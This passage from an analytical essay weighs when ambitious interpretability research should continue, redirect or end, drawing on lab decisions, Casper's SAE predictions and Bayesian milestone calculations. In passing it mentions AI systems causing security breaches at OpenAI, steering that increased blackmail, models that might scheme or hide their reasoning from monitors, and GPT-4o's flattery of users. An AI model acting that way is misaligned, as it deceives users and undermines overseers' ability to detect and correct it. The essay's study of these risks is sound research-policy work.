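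The laboratories also disagree about which models are worth studying. DeepMind holds projects on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard, because researchers can easily spend their time on quirks that don't occur in frontier models. OpenAI's sparse-circuit team thinks a complete explanation is possible because its models are small. Its strongest evidence that its findings are not such quirks is that a weakness it predicted from one circuit also appeared in ordinary dense models. But those models were about as capable as the sparse one and far less capable than frontier models.

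OpenAI's interest in Goodfire, where Cammarata works, had a more immediate cause. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's staff rushed in the summer of 2026 to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. It also reports that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during that period about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI explored buying the company for more than $5 billion.

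The price is poor evidence that Goodfire's methods work. A company worried about further breaches might reasonably pay a lot for a modest chance of understanding them, or for a team of experienced researchers. The published neuron results can't have started the summer conversations, because Cammarata's essay didn't come out until October. Altman may have heard about the work earlier, though, since he took a particular interest in it during the talks.

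On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire is one of four outside organizations that will independently evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The others are Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under protocols that also cover discussions with employees, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

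The rules on conflicts matter especially for Goodfire. OpenAI considered buying the company, and The Information describes it as backed by Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. Goodfire could have a financial reason to please OpenAI and an investor that would benefit from bad news about OpenAI. Neither would make Goodfire's findings wrong, but readers will need the disclosures and enough evidence to judge the findings for themselves.

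The assessment might also produce evidence about interpretability. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody knows whether Goodfire's neuron techniques apply to laboratories' own models, whose architectures are not public. An assessor working inside OpenAI is better placed to find out. But the assessment's stated purpose is to evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards, and Goodfire could do that well with methods that don't involve neurons.

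### Separating failure from urgency

A simple calculation shows why the reasons for a decision matter. Suppose the value of a year of ambitious work is

```
value = s × t × V
```

where s is the chance that the research succeeds, t is the chance that it does so in time to be useful, and V is what it would then be worth. With s = 0.2, t = 0.5 and V = 100, the value is 10. If a year of nearer-term work is worth 8, the laboratory should continue with the ambitious program.

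Poor results might lower s to 0.1, or faster progress in AI might lower t to 0.25. Either change would reduce the value to 5. A series of incidents might instead raise the value of nearer-term work from 8 to 15. The laboratory should switch to nearer-term work in each case, but only poor results show that the research itself is going worse than expected.

| Decision | Evidence that a method fell short | Evidence about urgency or opportunity |
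|---|---|---|
| DeepMind gives SAEs lower priority, March 2025 | SAE probes did worse than linear probes | Played little part |
| DeepMind turns to the pragmatic approach, December 2025 | Persistent reconstruction error, self-repair, slow progress | New kinds of misbehavior to study, possible short deadlines |
| Anthropic turns to nearer-term work, December 2026 | None among the reasons that open the update | Less informative written reasoning, incidents |
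| OpenAI seeks Goodfire's help, 2026 | Not an issue in the reported talks | Security breaches |

The March 2025 decision has the clearest evidence of failure, because the DeepMind team's own prediction about SAE probes was wrong, but that evidence concerns only one method. The later decisions have broader consequences but depend much more on urgency and judgment. Together, the decisions do not prove that ambitious interpretability has failed, because some of the evidence behind them is about security breaches, not neural networks.

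The distinction also affects what other researchers should do. If s has fallen, everyone has a reason to reconsider. If incidents have raised the value of nearer-term work at Anthropic, the old figure of 8 may still apply to a university group without access to the incident transcripts, in which case the group should carry on. DeepMind would partly disagree. It acknowledges that companies have better access to frontier models, training data and computing power, but thinks pragmatic work suits outsiders too, because simple methods tend to need less compute.

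The decisions at DeepMind and Anthropic are also not independent. DeepMind thanks Lindsey, Samuel Marks, Joshua Batson and Emmanuel Ameisen, all of Anthropic, for comments on drafts of its post, and uses Lindsey's work as its opening example. Researchers who read each other's drafts and learn from the same cases tend to reach similar conclusions. Their agreement is still evidence, since they know the methods better than almost anyone, but it is weaker evidence than if the two teams had reached the same view separately.

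### Whether anyone had set a stopping rule

None of the reasons above refers to a kill criterion, a result fixed in advance that would end a line of research or its funding. DeepMind explains its SAE decision by what it had learned, and doesn't cite a threshold that SAEs had failed to meet. It did make a prediction about SAE probes before testing them, which made the negative result more convincing, but it hadn't made continuing the research depend on that prediction. It now recommends limits on how long to explore an idea, but these are for individual projects.

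Anthropic set a public target for what interpretability should add to its alignment assessments by October 1, 2026, but it did not make continuing the research conditional on meeting that target.

The Alignment Research Center has come closer to a stopping rule. Before it knew whether its methods would work on trained networks, it said it would give up on any method that scales worse than training.

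## Proposed tests for continuing, redirecting or ending

Most people who want interpretability research to grow or shrink have not named a result that would change their minds. Existing proposals range from a general appeal to the field's record to a two-week limit.

### Judging by the record

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that interpretability's track record should determine how much attention it gets. They call its returns "roughly nonexistent". They would reduce the field's resources and plan on the assumption that it won't work out, but they don't say how much to cut or what result would justify reversing the cut.

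As evidence, they cite five methods that looked promising and then disappointed. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded most strongly to another kind. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months on a circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the components they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The other two methods are feature visualization, which produces images that activate a neuron, and SAEs.

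The pattern is worth taking seriously, especially since SAEs did badly on a random-network test much like the one for saliency maps. But five failures are not many. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough standard estimate, puts the chance of success after n straight failures at 1/(n + 2), or one in seven here. Those odds could justify funding if success would be very valuable. The true record is also probably better than these examples suggest, because Hendrycks and Hiscott chose them to make their case.

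They also favor representation engineering, an alternative that works with patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing the individual parts. Hendrycks has worked on this method, so he has a stake in the comparison. Still, a few months later, roughly this kind of method succeeded in steering Claude Sonnet 4.5. The record therefore better supports moving people to other work on model internals than ending such work.

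*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* has no threshold either, but one of its complaints suggests testing whether a program can predict behaviors before anyone has observed them. The complaint is that, as of 2023, researchers mostly used interpretability to explain things that other methods had already discovered. For example, behavioral measurements first showed that models suddenly learn to copy repeated text, and only then did researchers connect this to induction heads. OpenAI's sparse-circuit team made an advance prediction on a small scale when it predicted errors on very long lists.

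The essay also cites Evan Hubinger's eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two provide some means of combating deception. The essay put the field at level 2 and reported negative results at level 4. Levels like these are useful for describing progress, but they can't serve as a stopping rule without dates for reaching them.

### Usefulness compared with other methods

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, the skeptics in a 2023 dialogue with Neel Nanda, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, made a more definite demand. They wanted researchers to try to do something useful with interpretability and compare the result with other methods. They accepted that promising work might need support before it could compete, but they still cared about the final comparison. In their view, a line of research is worrying if it has neither a task on which its performance improves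 over time nor a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful.

Kantamneni and colleagues applied this kind of test to SAEs because researchers can't check the units against a language model's true concepts, which nobody knows. The results were negative, but *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* still calls it reasonable to continue with a more ambitious version of SAEs if a researcher has a promising direction. It asks people to keep hope for such a version separate from the belief that current SAEs are great.

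A subsidy is sensible, but without an end date it could protect a failing program forever. Suppose an internal tool's detection rate for planted flaws is 20 percentage points below that of the best black-box tool. If the gap is 12 points a year later and 6 points the year after that, the subsidy is probably working. If the gap is still 20 points, supporters need a new argument for the subsidy. A laboratory could decide in advance to end the subsidy if the gap has not halved within two years. It would have to measure the gap against the best black-box tool available at the time, not the one it started with.

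### How much an explanation must cover

The two sides in the dialogue also disagreed about how much an explanation should account for. Nanda's example of a good explanation concerned an attention head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of words the model would otherwise copy. The explanation accounted for 77 percent of the head's effect on the model's loss, and a more specific version accounted for 30 to 40 percent. The skeptical side asked why figures around 50 percent were a good sign, and suggested that large models need about 99 percent.

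The argument for 99 percent is that most of a model's measured performance comes from simple things that much weaker models can also do. Suppose a model that knows only how common each word is has a loss of 7.0, an older large model has a loss of 1.9, and a newer one has 1.8. The older model already has

```
(7.0 − 1.9) / (7.0 − 1.8) = 98 percent
```

of the newer model's improvement over word counts. An explanation covering 90 percent of the newer model's performance could leave out everything the older model can't do, including whatever makes the newer one dangerous. The skeptical side's own rough estimate was that an explanation covering less than 98 percent of GPT-4's performance would describe something no better than GPT-3.5.

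Nanda found this point compelling but wasn't convinced that interpretability needs anything like 99 percent. He thought much of the safety-relevant difference between the two models comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. He also thought the test itself might cause some of the performance loss, since any ablation puts the model in a somewhat unusual state. But he expected that ruling out deception by listing every feature would require about 99.9 percent.

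The threshold therefore depends on how the explanation will be used. A 99 percent explanation is far more than an auditor needs to find one flaw, but it is not enough to certify a model if the unexplained 1 percent contains the dangerous behavior.

A test suggested by skeptics avoids much of this problem. Researchers would choose a task on which a large model is far better than a small one, work out how the large model does it, and add that explanation to the small model. The goal is to close 80 percent of the gap, so if the small model scores 40 percent and the large one 90 percent, the small model would have to reach 80 percent with the explanation added. An explanation of basic grammar would not help, because the small model already knows it.

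### Predictions made in advance

In May 2024 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, which turned out to be *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Casper graded them on the day the paper came out, in *EIS XIII*. The full list appears in a prediction market, Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*:

| Prediction about the paper | Probability | Result |
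|---|---|---|
| People judge whether units look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers turn hand-picked units up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fixing a harmful behavior that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | No |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE that beats standard methods | 20% | No |
| Showing that inserting the SAE removes abilities its training data didn't cover | 20% | No |
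| Detecting unusual inputs by their reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| Adversarial training that disturbs SAE units | 10% | No |
| Fixing a new bug that the SAE's training data did not contain | 5% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits, not ones chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p points for each thing it did not do, where p is the predicted probability that the paper would do it. The total was −0.74, and Casper concluded that the paper had fallen short of expectations.

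This score is the number of things the paper did, 3, minus the number Casper expected, 3.74. If the predictions were independent and the probabilities correct, a paper would do three or fewer of these things about 43 percent of the time. So the score is very weak evidence that the paper was disappointing, even though Casper gave probabilities above 50 percent to the things it did and below 50 percent to the rest.

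The individual results are more useful than the total. Earlier papers had already achieved the first three items, so a program could repeat them without getting any closer to a practical payoff. The later items mostly required SAEs to do something useful and, in several cases, to beat an existing method. Casper objected that Anthropic kept showing hand-picked examples instead of making such comparisons. A laboratory that wants an informative forecast should leave out the easy items.

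The market was on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved to "no" in June 2025. Three were already done, so a "yes" required five of the remaining seven. Based on Casper's odds for a single paper, the chance of that was below 1 in 1,000, although a year of work by every laboratory would have raised it. The market's creator also presumed the answer was "no" and invited objections instead of checking each item. The fixed date was an improvement over forecasting "the next paper", which depends on how a team divides its work, but the high threshold made "no" almost certain from the start.

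### Google DeepMind's two-week rule

The most definite rule comes from Google DeepMind and applies to projects that begin with curiosity rather than a task. Researchers set a time limit in advance, aiming for two weeks. Every few days they ask what the main idea is and whether they are stuck on an unproductive tangent. When the time is up, they look, ideally with someone outside the project, for a proxy task that could validate their findings. If they can't find one but want to continue, they may set one more time limit, after which they should stop.

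The task can be as simple as predicting that a certain intervention will have a certain effect, but researchers should not express the result only in interpretability terms. The team considers "steering with this vector increases blackmail" better evidence than the claim that an SAE unit has a causal effect and appears to represent awareness of being tested. It judges a proxy task by whether success would make researchers believe they had made progress toward the larger goal. This is a good question, but a stopping rule also requires them to decide what a failure would show.

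One of the projects DeepMind cites as an example would have broken the rule. Researchers supervised by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and tried things for a month or two without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character, which led them to ask whether holding the model to that direction would make it resist jailbreaks. A limit of two two-week periods might have ended the project before they reached that concrete question.

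DeepMind thinks such exceptions are justified for Lindsey's team, partly because of the team's research taste. But researchers attached to a project are poorly placed to judge their own taste. The post's appendix is also more lenient than its main text. It describes the limit as a check-in, after which researchers may continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress, and allows longer periods for work such as developing new architectures.

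The rule also can't end a program, because researchers who drop one approach after two weeks may try another on the same problem. A laboratory could adapt it by counting failed attempts. If one attempt in ten should yield a validated result in a promising area, 30 failures in a row would happen only about 4 percent of the time. The one in ten is illustrative, but a laboratory could estimate its own rate from earlier projects.

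### Knowledge that outlasts current models

One reason for patience is that the most dangerous systems may not exist yet. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao expects artificial general intelligence to look very different from current models and wants knowledge that will still apply to it. Gao compares a safety method that works for unknown reasons to a software fix found by changing settings until the problem went away. Nobody can tell when such a fix will fail. Someone who understands why a method works is more likely to notice when it stops working on a new model.

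Gao also compares full understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect a running program directly. Without one, the programmer adds print statements and guesses from a few values at a time, which may take many experiments and can support a misleading explanation. Direct inspection matters most when two explanations predict the same behavior, as when a model might be either honest or scheming.

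A commenter on Gao's post argues that simpler methods may only work up to a point, because developers who optimize against a signal from inside a model make the model more likely to hide what the signal detects. A fuller understanding might let developers correct the cause of a problem instead, and might also be harder to evade. The commenter thinks a research agenda should count as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

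These arguments show why success would be valuable, but they don't make it more likely. They also depend on findings carrying over to new models, and the evidence for that is mixed. Google DeepMind says that much of the field's work transfers badly, but a weakness that OpenAI's team predicted from a sparse circuit did carry over to dense models.

Researchers who ask for patience on these grounds could therefore test their findings on each new generation of models. Before examining a new model, they would write down which of their old explanations should still hold and what behavior to expect. If the predictions usually fail, the program is producing knowledge about old models, and the main reason for patience no longer applies.

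Gao also argues that interpretability, like AI development, can progress rapidly without a precise definition of its goal, as long as its measures leave room for improvement. But AI companies' models kept improving on their benchmarks, while interpretability methods still score zero on Gao's strictest tests. Room for improvement is a reason for patience only if scores on the next-hardest tests are rising.

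### Breakthroughs without a plan

Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who raised the examples of Newton and Darwin in a comment on DeepMind's post, also complained of a "marginalist" mindset in AI safety more broadly. Rohin Shah objected that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Ngo then distinguished engineering work on alignment from more scientific work, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and asked for more of the scientific work.

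Scientists can often test whether a discovery is true, even though Ngo is right that they often can't foresee how people will use it. Newton's mechanics correctly predicted the motions of the planets long before engineers used it to design machines. He was just as curious about alchemy, but his many years of work on it produced no lasting result. Newton's example therefore supports funding work without a plan for its use, but not without tests.

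Christopher Potts makes a related argument from the history of AI in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He recalls that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end and treated computer-generated text as a niche topic, and that reinforcement learning went from deeply unfashionable to central almost overnight. Because he has seen several such reversals, he is reluctant to dismiss any field and prefers to assess its claims one by one.

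Potts lists fields that succeeded, so the list has the opposite bias to Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of methods that disappointed. Estimating how often persisting with an unfashionable field succeeds would also require counting the fields that stayed unproductive, which people tend to forget. The history is still a good reason not to treat a field's low reputation as evidence against it.

Potts also replies to more specific objections, arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up. Potts cites research on induction heads that led to better model architectures, and other internal analysis that improved image models. These payoffs make AI more capable but don't obviously make it safer.

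Potts conceded in August 2025 that interpretability had no success story in safety. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed from its behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, analyzing the model's internals did not help anyone anticipate or fix the problem. The Sonnet 4.5 work soon afterward is a better case for interpretability, though it used a simple steering vector.

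Potts suggests that someone whose livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk should rely mainly on adversarial behavioral testing in the near term, while also investing seriously in interpretability over the long term for when those tests begin to fail. This is a coherent reason to continue a program without a current payoff. It also implies a test, which is whether the program becomes more useful relative to behavioral testing as models get better at recognizing tests or hiding their reasoning.

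Eric Ho, of the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks it is too early to stop. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, he guesses that fewer than 150 people were working on interpretability full time in 2025, most of them for only a few years. Three years of work by 150 people is 450 person-years, which is little for a new science, so a lack of results is weaker evidence for stopping than it would be in a large field. Ho's company would benefit from more investment, but that doesn't affect the argument. The argument weakens as the field grows, so anyone who relies on it should say how many person-years would be enough.

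### Evidence from research funding

Research on science funding gives some support to patience. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared life scientists in the United States funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with those funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI tolerates early failure and gives its investigators time to experiment. NIH grants have short review cycles, deliverables set in advance, and renewal policies that are unforgiving of failure.

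Scientists who win HHMI support are already unusually successful, so a simple comparison with NIH-funded scientists would be unfair. Azoulay and colleagues therefore gave more weight to NIH-funded scientists who resembled the HHMI investigators, then compared how the two groups' output changed over time. The HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved in new directions. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished".

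This is better evidence than a list of famous discoveries because it has a comparison group. But there are several reasons why it might not apply to an interpretability program:

- The measure of success was high-impact papers. Interpretability has already produced many of those, and the question is whether they make AI safer.
- HHMI chooses its investigators, and may see promise that the researchers' statistical adjustment missed.
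- HHMI investigators get several advantages together, so the comparison can't show how much tolerance of failure contributed.
- Life scientists don't usually face a date after which their discoveries would come too late.

The study also compares two ways of treating individual scientists, not ways of deciding whether to continue a program. A laboratory could follow HHMI's example by promising its researchers that they won't lose their jobs if a project fails, and still end the program if it misses a major milestone after several years. Researchers who know they will move to other work if the program ends may report bad results more honestly.

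ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, sets technical milestones for its projects and can end those that fall behind. A battery project has a clearer target than an attempt to understand a neural network, because engineers can measure how much energy a battery stores. An interpretability program can use milestones this way only to the extent that it can measure progress toward its goal.

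### What a missed milestone should change

A simple calculation shows how good a milestone has to be. Suppose a laboratory gives its ambitious program a 20 percent chance of success. It sets a milestone that a program on track to succeed would miss 30 percent of the time, and any other program would miss 90 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the new chance of success is

```
if missed:  (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 8 percent
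if met:     (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 64 percent
```

If a program on track would miss the milestone 80 percent of the time instead of 30, a miss lowers the estimate only to about 18 percent. It would take about nine independent misses of this kind to do as much as one miss of the first kind. The table adds two other kinds of milestone, again starting from 20 percent:

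| Milestone | Missed by programs on track | Missed by others | Chance of success if missed | Chance of success if met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the two well | 30% | 90% | 8% | 64% |
| Separates them badly | 80% | 90% | 18% | 33% |
| Very ambitious | 90% | 99% | 19% | 71% |
| Very easy | 1% | 10% | 2% | 22% |

Building a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1 within a year would be a very ambitious milestone. Meeting it would be excellent news, but missing it would show almost nothing, so it would be useless as a criterion for ending the program. Casper's first three predictions are closer to very easy milestones. Failing to find any units that look coherent would have been a terrible sign for SAEs, but finding them was very weak evidence of success.

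Whether a missed milestone should end the program also depends on the alternatives. In the earlier example of a laboratory's choice, a year of ambitious work was worth s × 0.5 × 100, where s is the chance of success, and a year of nearer-term work was worth 8. The two are equal when s is 16 percent. Missing the milestone that separates programs well would lower s to 8 percent, and the laboratory should switch. After a miss on the one that separates them badly, s would be 18 percent and the laboratory should still continue, so that milestone can't serve as a stopping rule.

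The estimates of how often on-track and failing programs would miss a milestone are judgments, and people will be tempted to revise them after a miss. Supporters may decide that any program would have missed it. If they raise the figure for on-track programs from 30 to 80 percent, the probability that this program is on track falls to 18 percent instead of 8, which is enough to save it. A laboratory should therefore write down both figures before the work begins. It could ask the program's researchers how often an on-track program would miss, and skeptics how often a failing one would.

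### The cost of waiting

Waiting for a milestone also takes time, which may be scarce. Suppose that incidents have raised the value of nearer-term work to 15 a year, while the ambitious program is still worth 10. Continuing the program for two years to test the better milestone then gives up 2 × 5, or 10, in value. The program has a 22 percent chance of meeting the milestone. If it does, its value rises to about 32 a year, which is 17 more than nearer-term work. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 0.22 × 17, or about 3.7, for each useful year that remains after the test.

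If the research will still be useful for ten years, eight years remain after the test and the gain is about 30, well above the cost of 10. If it will be useful for only three years, one year remains and the gain is 3.7, which is below the cost. The break-even point is a little under five years, so the laboratory should wait only if it expects the research to stay useful for at least that long. Google DeepMind gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence arrives in two to five years, a range almost entirely below the break-even point.

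A laboratory that expects to have little time can choose a milestone it can test sooner, even if that milestone is somewhat worse at distinguishing good programs from bad ones. It can also keep a smaller team. If a fifth of the staff could reach the same milestone in the same two years, the test would cost 2 instead of 10 and would be worth running even with only three years left. A smaller team would probably take longer, although AI agents doing interpretability research could make up some of the difference.

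### Thresholds for each measure

For each measure, the table below gives the results that would favor continuing, redirecting or ending. Redirecting means keeping the researchers but changing the method or the aim. Ending means stopping the line of research that the measure tests, since poor results from one method don't rule out another. A laboratory should end the whole ambitious program only if several lines fail, including at least one that doesn't depend on the same kind of unit as the others.

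The numbers marked as illustrative are starting points, and a laboratory should replace them with its own before it sees the results.

| Measure | Favors continuing | Favors redirecting | Favors ending | Origin of the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | The model keeps 99% of its performance with rebuilt activations | Error falls for a year but results on tasks don't improve | Nothing on this measure alone | 99% adapted from *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*; the rest illustrative |
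| Quality of the units | Activations simulated from descriptions replace a whole layer's and keep half the effective compute | Units from a random network score nearly as well | Two different kinds of unit fail the random-network test | Simulation test from *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*; the thresholds illustrative |
| Share of behavior explained | Circuits correctly predict 8 of 10 new errors | Circuits pass only lenient ablations | No circuit in a current model improves on strict tests in three years | Strict tests from *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*; the thresholds illustrative |
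| Full understanding of tiny models | Estimates match random sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo models | Methods still work only on random weights after 12 months | Methods scale worse than training | Continuing and ending from ARC; redirecting illustrative |
| Exhaustive search for dangerous features | The search finds 99.9% of planted features, including rare ones | It finds many but not all, which is enough for audits | It still finds under 90% after a tenfold increase in dictionary size | 99.9% adapted from Nanda's estimate; the rest illustrative |
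| Success in audits | Internal tools add 10 points to the best black-box tools across 50 different flaws | They help only with flaws planted in one particular way | They add nothing in three successive yearly games | All illustrative |
| Results on real models | An internal method beats the best simple one on a safety task | A project has no proxy task after two weeks and one extension | The gap to simple methods has not halved after two years of subsidy | Comparison from *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*; time limit from Google DeepMind, which would stop the project; ending illustrative |
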